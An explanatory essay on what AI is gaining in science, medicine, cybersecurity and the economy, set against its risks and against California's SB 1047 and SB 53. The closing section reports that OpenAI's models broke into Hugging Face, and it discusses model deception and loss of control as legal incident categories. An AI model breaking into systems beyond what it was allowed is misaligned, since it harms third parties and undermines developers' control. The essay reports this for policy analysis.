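CRISPR is a defence system in bacteria that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Researchers first noticed it as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude found a similar pattern in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

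About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed repeating DNA beside the gene for a strange-looking enzyme, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

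In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why ordinary software might have missed the system. This software sorts sequences by features researchers choose in advance, so it overlooks other kinds of anomaly. Claude read the DNA directly and recognised that the repeats were unusual. In the laboratory, the team found that the repeats are highly active while the virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes.

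It is also unclear whether Claude found it first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding" and that he had shared drafts of it with Claude. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the company suggested. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' conversations. Anthropic also acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claims only to have recognised the repeats beside it.

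The dispute affects how much credit AI should get for the benefits. The value of a discovery depends on how much sooner people have it than they otherwise would. If Mestre's team was about to publish, Claude brought the discovery forward by perhaps a few months, even if the agents did all the work themselves. AI deserves much more credit for findings that nobody else was close to making.

Any medical use is probably far away. Scientists noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987, turned the system into an editing tool in 2012 and saw regulators approve the first medicine based on it in 2023. If the new system took half as long to go from discovery to approval, a medicine would arrive in 2044. AI might speed up the thinking, but somebody still has to do the experiments. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London, quoted by Scripps News, thinks robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off laboratory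 tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

### New medicines

Many modern medicines work by attaching to a target in the body. Designing a protein that binds to a new target used to take months, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. Narrow AI models made this much faster, but experts still spend days or weeks running them, and Claude can take over some of that work. Anthropic also claims that its Mythos 5 model made parts of drug design about ten times faster, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

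Narrow systems deserve much of the credit for such advances. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, learned from specialised data that scientists had collected for decades, and its makers won a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. A team led by Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR gene editing, used AI to design a DNA-cutting enzyme unlike any in nature, as Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* describes.

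But a well-designed molecule often fails in people. One of the most advanced AI-designed drugs in 2025 was rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule, and published the results of a 71-patient trial in *Nature Medicine*. After 12 weeks, patients on the best-performing dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people, and the best of several doses tends to look good partly by luck.

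### Whether AI could cure most diseases by 2036

The forecasts are far more ambitious. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He has personal reasons to want cures quickly, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he argues in the same essay for slowing AI development to let work on its risks keep up, so he evidently doesn't think the prospect of cures justifies going as fast as possible.

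Drug development is slow even when researchers have a good candidate. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, studied drugs in development between 2011 and 2020 and found these averages:

| Stage | Length | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| First trials, mainly for safety | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Trials for early signs of benefit | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Large trials | 3.3 years | 58% |
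| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% |

Altogether this takes 10.5 years on average, and only about 8% of drugs pass every stage. A drug that entered its first trial in December 2026 and took that long would reach patients in mid-2037, just after Amodei's deadline. Faster design makes little difference. If design took one year of a 12-year total, making it ten times faster would save less than 11 months.

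AI could help more by choosing better drug candidates. If it doubled the share that pass the second stage, about 16% would succeed instead of 8%. Patients would get twice as many new medicines from the same number of trials, but each one would still take about ten years.

Amodei answered this objection in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, arguing that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need a great deal of evidence to detect any benefit. The mathematics supports this argument, since the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many patients. Covid vaccines also showed how fast trials can be. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December.

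But Covid vaccines were unusually easy to test quickly. So many people were catching Covid that researchers needed only a few months to see whether vaccinated volunteers caught it less often. Governments also paid for factories before the results came in. A drug to prevent dementia might have to be tested for many years, however well it works, because the disease develops slowly. Some side effects also take years to appear.

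Even an approved cure may not reach most patients. Doctors have been able to cure nearly all cases of hepatitis C since about 2014, but the World Health Organization estimates that the disease killed 242,000 people in 2022. Many of them did not know they were infected or could not get the drugs.

Amodei's forecast is therefore much more plausible if "cure" means finding a treatment that would work than if it means that most patients receive one. In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, 98% of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They are probably right, although people who use ChatGPT for research are likely to be more optimistic than others. But predicting faster discovery is a much weaker claim than predicting cures for most diseases within a decade.

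### Finding software flaws to repair or exploit

In software security, defenders and attackers rely on the same skill of finding flaws, which defenders repair and attackers use to break in.

Security organisations record tens of thousands of new software flaws a year, and attackers exploit only a small share of them. If AI doubled the number of known flaws and that share stayed the same, attackers would exploit twice as many.

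The flaws that AI finds in existing software were already there, and attackers might have found them anyway. Each repair makes the software safer, so a surge in discoveries could be good in the long run. In the short run, people have to write, test and install the repairs. Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, and AI could report flaws faster than they can fix them.

Defenders have a head start as long as the best models stay under their developers' control, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are somewhat weaker. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports AISI's estimate that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. Attackers can therefore expect to download models about as good at hacking as today's best within months. In June,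 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned of AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these abilities from malicious people. If so, the head start is valuable only if defenders use it to repair flaws, and finding more flaws will not help much if repairs can't keep up.

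### What Moonshot gave up

Developers can also make a model worse at hacking. Before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the model's training. It also trained a similar version without these cuts, so it could measure the difference. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

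| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points. Without them, the new model would have gained 57 points over its predecessor, so the safeguard removed only about a sixth of the gain. Moonshot kept the general coding material, and general coding skill evidently still enables a model to hack well.

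Moonshot said it did not want to release a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The cuts seem to have achieved this among the open models in the table. Without them, K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model, but as released it scored lower. An attacker could still download DeepSeek's stronger model, so one company's restraint does little unless others match it.

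The safeguard also limits defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, especially old systems that get little attention, but an organisation using K3.1 Pro for this loses some of the same ability that an attacker loses. China's proposed export controls raise a similar problem, because they would restrict AI tools for discovering flaws as well as ban exports of tools for making malware.

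Ordinary programmers seem to lose little from the cuts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scores 65.7% on a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. It also beats Kimi K3 on the company's own coding test, 61.2% to 55.95%. But K3.1 Pro had much more training than K3, which could hide a loss from the cuts. Measuring that loss would require comparing K3.1 Pro's coding scores with and without the cuts. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praises the company's frankness about hacking but warns that its announcement is a launch post, not a technical report.

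### Vaccines, viruses and biology safeguards

Vaccine designers need to know which parts of a virus the immune system recognises and how the virus might change to avoid it. An attacker could use the same knowledge to look for a virus that existing vaccines would not stop. AAP's *Basecamp Research brings EDEN's antibiotic and vaccine design models to Claude Science*, a company press release, describes a model that picks promising vaccine targets, a step that can take months in the laboratory. It is difficult to make that kind of help widely available without some of it reaching people who would misuse it.

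An attacker also needs to make and spread the virus, and the need for practical laboratory skills should slow down attackers as it does biologists. But an attacker doesn't need to prove that a virus is safe, get a regulator's approval or manufacture billions of doses, so the slowest parts of drug development hold back defenders much more than attackers.

Anthropic has responded by blocking some uses of its models. Its Fable 5 model passes some sensitive biology questions to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. According to pharmaphorum, Anthropic said that Fable 5 handled 95% of cases itself, while researchers complained that the safeguards interfered with legitimate work, including research on Alzheimer's disease. If each question had a 5% chance of being passed on, a researcher who asked 20 questions would have a 64% chance of having at least one passed on. The chance may be higher for biologists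 if the 95% figure includes users from other fields.

The blogger Cremieux argues in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that Anthropic's warnings about biology could lead to harsh regulation and hold back new therapies for decades. Harsh regulation might do that, but a researcher loses far less by getting an answer from a slightly older model. Developers could also reduce that loss by giving verified scientists fuller access, although somebody would have to decide whom to trust.

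### AI as protection against other catastrophes

An essay in Persuasion argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. If someone used AI to design a deadly virus, others could use the same AI to develop a vaccine against it, or even a universal vaccine that also works against natural viruses. AI might also help to prevent asteroid strikes, runaway climate change and mass starvation after supply chains collapse. On this view, a ban on superintelligence might leave people without the tools they need to survive.

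This is a good reason to count the risks that AI reduces as well as those it adds. Suppose the other risks of catastrophe add up to *q*, AI removes a share *s* of them, and it adds a new risk *r*. If the probabilities are small, AI makes humanity safer overall only if

*sq* > *r*

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that various dangers would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future within a century. He gave asteroids and comets one chance in a million, natural pandemics one in 10,000, and climate change and nuclear war about one in 1,000 each. If AI removed all these risks, that would justify an added risk from AI of only about 0.2%. Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics much higher, at one in 30. If AI removed that too, the acceptable added risk would rise to about 3.5%, well below the one in ten he gave for AI.

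Ord's figures are his own judgements, and someone who thinks AI is much safer than he does could reach the opposite conclusion. But the figures suggest that most of the protection AI could offer would come from preventing engineered pandemics, a danger that AI could also increase. Whether AI makes people safer therefore depends on whether defences are in place before attacks happen.

Covid shows how much it matters whether a vaccine is ready before an outbreak. When Britain began the first mass vaccinations with a fully tested vaccine in December 2020, about 1.5 million people worldwide had already died by official counts. Moderna designed its vaccine in days, so an AI that did it in minutes would have saved little time. AI could help much more by speeding up testing and manufacture, or by producing a universal vaccine that people could take before an outbreak. But a universal vaccine would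 still need years of trials, and attackers might have access to powerful biology models throughout.

MIRI's draft treaty exempts narrow systems, so the essay's objection to a ban is weaker if those systems can do much of the work on vaccines. But limiting a system to one field is less reassuring in biology than in driving. A model limited to virology could not take over the world, but it might still help someone start a pandemic.

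## Economic growth and lost jobs

AI could do a great deal of good by making goods and services cheaper to produce, even if it cured no diseases. A lawyer who drafts a contract in one hour instead of two can charge less or take on more clients. AI could also speed up research, which might be worth more because faster invention raises growth year after year, while a cheaper contract is a one-off saving.

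In the most extreme case, machines would replace labour altogether. Today a company that builds a second factory has to find people to work in it, so the supply of workers limits growth. If machines could do every job, including making more machines, output could double each time the number of machines doubled. Doubling every two years would mean growth of about 41% a year.

### Why the estimates differ so much

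To estimate the gain from cheaper tasks, economists multiply three numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those where companies adopt it × cost saving per task

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu put these at about 20%, 23% and 14%. The result was a gain of only 0.7% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Because the numbers multiply, modest disagreements about each of them lead to a huge disagreement about the total:

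| Assumptions | Tasks affected | Adopted | Saving per task | Gain over ten years | Added growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 14% | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| Each number doubled | 40% | 46% | 29% | 5.3% | 0.5 points |
| Each number tripled | 60% | 69% | 43% | 18% | 1.7 points |

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula but interpreted the evidence themselves. Mint's *Fears of job losses caused by AI automation are vastly exaggerated* gives their range as 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68, which is ten times Acemoglu's figure. The evidence supports a wide range of estimates. In one study of customer-service agents, an AI assistant raised productivity by 14% in the first month but by about 25% after three months, so the saving depends on when researchers measure it.

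Acemoglu's inputs describe early chatbots, which could not work alone for long. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task frontier models can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. AI can almost certainly affect more than 20% of tasks now. Aghion and Bunel regard their median as a lower bound because it leaves out any speed-up in research.

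At the other extreme, some forecasts predict explosive growth, which the researcher Tom Davidson defined in a 2021 report as more than 30% a year. An economy growing that fast doubles in less than three years. Such forecasts assume that AI can do nearly all work, including research, so that more output pays for more machines, which produce more ideas. Otherwise, Jones argues, the tasks that still need humans limit growth. If AI made half the tasks in every product free, costs would fall by half and output could double, but growth would then return to normal unless AI took over more tasks. Even if AI made 90% of the tasks free, output could rise only tenfold.

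### What the figures for 2026 show

American productivity is growing faster than it did before the pandemic, but not explosively. Output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts average growth at 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

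The difference of 0.7 points happens to match Aghion and Bunel's median, but it is weak evidence that AI had an effect. The period since 2019 includes three years before ChatGPT came out, and the latest year was slightly worse than the average. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) lists AI as one of several possible causes, along with better use of existing workers.

Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and GDP includes this construction whether or not the AI makes anyone more productive. The companies that use AI spend far less. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a regional branch of the US central bank, surveys firms in its area every August. Its report *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) found that 61% of service firms used AI in 2026, up from 25% two years earlier. But three-quarters of service firms called their investment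 minimal to modest, and at the median firm that had adopted AI, only 17% of workers used it.

Firms may not need to invest much to use AI, because most rent it by subscription. Patria.cz's *Víkendář* reports that, according to economists at the US central bank, extra capital per worker accounted for only about 15% of the short-term productivity gains that firms attributed to AI. In the 1990s, by contrast, investment in equipment drove much of the improvement in productivity.

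Workers' pay has not kept up with recent productivity gains. Real hourly pay rose 1.0% in the year that productivity rose 2.1%. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share has been declining since about 2000, so AI can't be the main cause, but machines that replace workers would push it down further.

### Warnings about jobs

In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) cites his forecast and Acemoglu's as the two ends of the debate.

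On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence letter, "We Must Act Now". They warned of an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame", as Global News' *‘We must act now’ on AI’s economic impacts, says economists* reports. They mentioned both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. Within days nearly 2,000 people had signed, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

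Acemoglu also signed the letter (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). His signature is consistent with his low estimate of growth, because a technology can displace many workers while adding little to output. Business Today's *Rare global appeal by 200+ experts* notes that the letter asks governments to prepare for the change, not to slow AI down.

Economists who expect a big change disagree about its direction. A month before the letter, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

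### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence of harm comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It divided occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

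Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. New graduates may be more affected because they rely on textbook knowledge, which AI has also learned, while older colleagues know things that nobody has written down.

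It is harder to show that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers' employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, then allowed for other differences between those occupations:

| Allowing for | Gap, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18% |
| Working from home | 15% |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9% |
| All three | 8%, not statistically significant |

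Allowing for education makes the biggest difference. Graduates may be having trouble for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the 18% figure overstates AI's effect. But if AI replaces the skills that graduates learn, allowing for education hides part of its effect. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), by the same researchers, acknowledges that the gap is also larger in their data than in national surveys.

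Government records show a similar pattern. A Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the industries most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Using household surveys, the Dallas Fed found that exposure was linked to falling employment only among young workers. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* attributes the decline mainly to fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce.

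A European Central Bank study of American workers of all ages found that employment fell by more than 4% between 2019 and 2025 in the occupations AI could most easily replace, such as graphic design, and rose by 13% in the least replaceable, such as electrical work. The study found no significant effect on wages, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ βλέπει περιορισμένη επίδραση της AI στην απασχόληση των ΗΠΑ* (2026).

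The main counterargument is that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, as Frank and colleagues showed using unemployment insurance records. The rise closely followed interest rates, and once the researchers controlled for these, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. Insurance records miss graduates who never found a first job, so the researchers also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 or later entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT.

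Job advertisements are also evidence against AI as the cause of lost jobs. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) found that advertisements for occupations exposed to AI began to decline before ChatGPT, and that the gap between these and other occupations stopped widening after 2023. Advertisements for junior and senior positions declined together. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, those for junior positions should have fallen further.

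A more direct test is to compare employers that adopted AI with those that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official pay records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, using a chatbot had not changed average earnings or hours by more than 2%. Employment of young people in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), an American study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger concluded instead that firms adopting AI hired fewer juniors. But that study inferred adoption from job advertisements, which is less reliable than asking workers.

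The doubters' evidence is strong for the first two years after ChatGPT and much weaker for 2026. The Danish records end in December 2024 and the American insurance records in October 2025, before companies had much experience with AI agents. The payroll gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked, and Tucker attributes at most a quarter of the decline to monetary policy. AI has therefore probably reduced the hiring of young people in some office jobs, but by less than the full 19%. In a similarly moderate estimate, the economists Rodgers and Kassens attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive.

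Layoffs due to AI remain rare. In the New York Fed's survey, 4% of service firms that used AI had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, up from 1% a year earlier. About 15% had hired fewer people because of AI, 13% had hired more, and over a third had retrained staff.

Amodei's forecast would require entry-level office employment to fall much faster than it has so far. If employment of young people in the most exposed occupations is a fair guide, entry-level office employment has fallen by about 3% a year since November 2022. It would have to fall by about 14% a year from now on to reach half its 2022 level by May 2030. AI is improving quickly enough that nobody can rule this out.

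### Who gains and who loses

A rise in total income can hide serious losses. Suppose 100 people each earn $50,000. AI raises the pay of 95 of them by $2,000 and cuts the pay of the other five by $30,000. Total income rises by $40,000, but money is worth more to people who have less of it. In Jones's model with γ = 1, the five people's combined loss of welfare is nearly a quarter larger than the other 95 people's combined gain.

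Each winner could pay about $1,600 to compensate the losers and still be about $400 better off. But the winners won't pay unless a government taxes them, and governments sometimes end such help. A US programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports began in 1962 but stopped approving new groups of workers in 2022. Compensation is even harder when the winners live in another country. If an American company's AI replaces a call centre in Manila, the Philippine government may have little power to tax the profits.

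Compensation also has to reach the right people. Athreya (2026), in *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring*, observes that most workers specialise, so a sudden fall in the value of one skill can leave them with no other skill to sell. He mentions retraining, a stronger safety net and a universal basic income as possible remedies, though each could have unintended consequences. A young person who is never hired is harder to help than one who is dismissed, because nobody can identify the job lost to AI.

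Losing a job can also harm people in ways other than lost pay. Sullivan and von Wachter reported in 2009 that long-serving men in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs had death rates 50% to 100% higher in the following year. A man laid off at 40 could expect to live 1 to 1.5 years less, they found. A basic income might prevent some of those deaths, but it would not replace a person's colleagues, status or daily routine. Still, some people who dislike their work or whose work damages their health would be glad to lose it if they kept the income.

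### What a slower pace would cost

Slowing AI down delays most of its economic benefits and loses only some of them. Suppose AI would add one percentage point to annual growth for ten years, leaving output about 10% higher from then on. Starting a year late would delay each gain by a year, for a total loss of about 10% of one year's output. Never having AI would lose about 4.5 years' output over half a century, so a year's delay would lose about 2% of the benefit.

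In the United States, 10% of a year's output is about $8,500 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, it would be worth giving up that much to lower everyone's risk of death by 0.085 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,200. A year's delay that reduced extinction risk by more than this would be worthwhile, leaving aside any deaths that AI could have prevented in the meantime.

Delay would forgo more income if AI made growth explosive or permanently faster. If AI permanently raised growth from 2% to 10%, a year's delay would leave people about 7% poorer at any later date than without it. With γ = 1, the value in Jones's tables most favourable to growth, a person with 40 years to live should still accept the delay if it lowered extinction risk by about one percentage point.

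These calculations probably overstate the cost of slowing only frontier AI, because companies could go on adopting existing models. In the second row of the table of growth estimates, AI can affect 40% of tasks and save 29% on each. If adoption rose from 23% to 69% without any better models, the productivity gain would triple, from 2.7% to 8%.

Some losses would be permanent, because people who died or retired during the delay would miss benefits that others received later.

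A slower pace would also postpone the harm to workers and give them more time to adjust. Anton Korinek, one of the letter's organisers, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Suppose an occupation has to shrink by half and 3% of its workers retire each year. Over 23 years, employers could manage this just by not replacing people who retire. Over five years, only 14% of the workforce would retire, and another 36% would have to leave. Even the slower decline would close the occupation to young people, but they would have time to find out before choosing what to study.

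## California's two AI safety bills

On September 29, 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have forbidden AI companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Exactly a year later, he signed Senate Bill 53, which mostly requires companies to explain how they handle such risks.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training with more than a hundredth of that much computing.

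Wiener wanted to prevent "critical harm", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines mainly as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

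Harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere did not count. These disasters are much smaller than human extinction, but precautions against them might also make extinction less likely.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, publish a safety plan and be able to shut the model down promptly. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who was using them to train such models.

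If a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model with $1 billion in training computation costs, the maximum would have been $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for a later one.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

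According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, Wiener argued for the bill by saying, "Let's not wait for something bad to happen." The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed him. Gluck (2024) reports in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, resisted. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation and threatened California's lead in the industry.

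In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state can't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

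The objection about small models has some merit. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, as MIRI's researchers estimate, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2024 would cost about $11 million in 2026. The bill let a state agency change the computing threshold every year, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed, so the bill would not have covered cheap models with dangerous abilities. That is a reason to cover more models, whereas Newsom's other objection is a reason to require less of them. Wiener complained that the governor's criticisms ranged widely and included the claim that the bill did not go far enough, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

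The objection about basic functions is weaker. A general-purpose model that plans holidays for most of its users can also look for flaws in a power company's software, so its danger doesn't depend on what people usually ask it to do.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked for advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. In June 2025 the group recommended more transparency and a system for reporting incidents. It also advised lawmakers to focus on the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with older tools, such as search engines. Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, and then expanded it to include some of these recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) calls the result "a very light-touch approach".

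| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the full duties | Every developer of such a model | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties or, in most cases, $500 million of damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
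| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces the danger, and how it uses outside experts to check this work. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment with each new model. It must regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally, since a model can do harm before it is released.

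The law sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. A company must follow its own framework and may not mislead the public about it, and the attorney general can punish a company that breaks its commitments. But the company decides what the framework requires, so the attorney general can't punish it for committing to very little.

Both bills protect whistleblowers, although SB 53 protects only employees whose work concerns safety incidents and leaves out contractors. Both also include plans for a public computing cluster for researchers.

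In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) blames technology industry lobbying for weakening SB 53. The committee's analysis supports this. To satisfy opponents, legislators removed audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill, but several business groups still opposed it or asked for more changes.

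Like SB 1047, SB 53 selects models by the amount of computing used to train them, a flaw Newsom had criticised in the earlier bill. Its revenue threshold leaves another gap, because a start-up with a dangerous model and few customers must report incidents but otherwise needs to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. From 2027 a state department will recommend yearly updates to the definitions that set these thresholds, but only the legislature can make them. The two bills differ much more in the burden they place on companies than in how they select models, so Newsom's objection to size thresholds was probably not decisive in 2024.

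### How the two bills describe the benefits

SB 1047 begins by listing what AI could do for Californians, including advances in medicine, wildfire prevention and climate science, and SB 53 begins with much the same list. Both bills set a dollar threshold for the harm, but neither quantifies the benefits.

Newsom did not give a figure either. In his veto message, he notes that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which shows how much the state had at stake but not how much SB 1047 would have cost it. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he writes of the need to "balance innovation with public safety" but again gives no estimate for either.

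In 2026 California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Investment is money spent in the hope of a benefit, so this figure doesn't measure the benefit itself. A cost-benefit analysis of either bill would have to estimate how much of AI's value the bill would prevent or delay. For SB 53 that amount seems to be very small, since all this money arrived while the bill was law.

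### Enforcement after the Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the break-in, but it is unclear whether SB 53 required the company to report it. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and the break-in injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 had a broader definition, which included any unrequested behaviour by a model that clearly made critical harm more likely.

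In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models for such behaviour during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both legal grounds are much older and more general than SB 53. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

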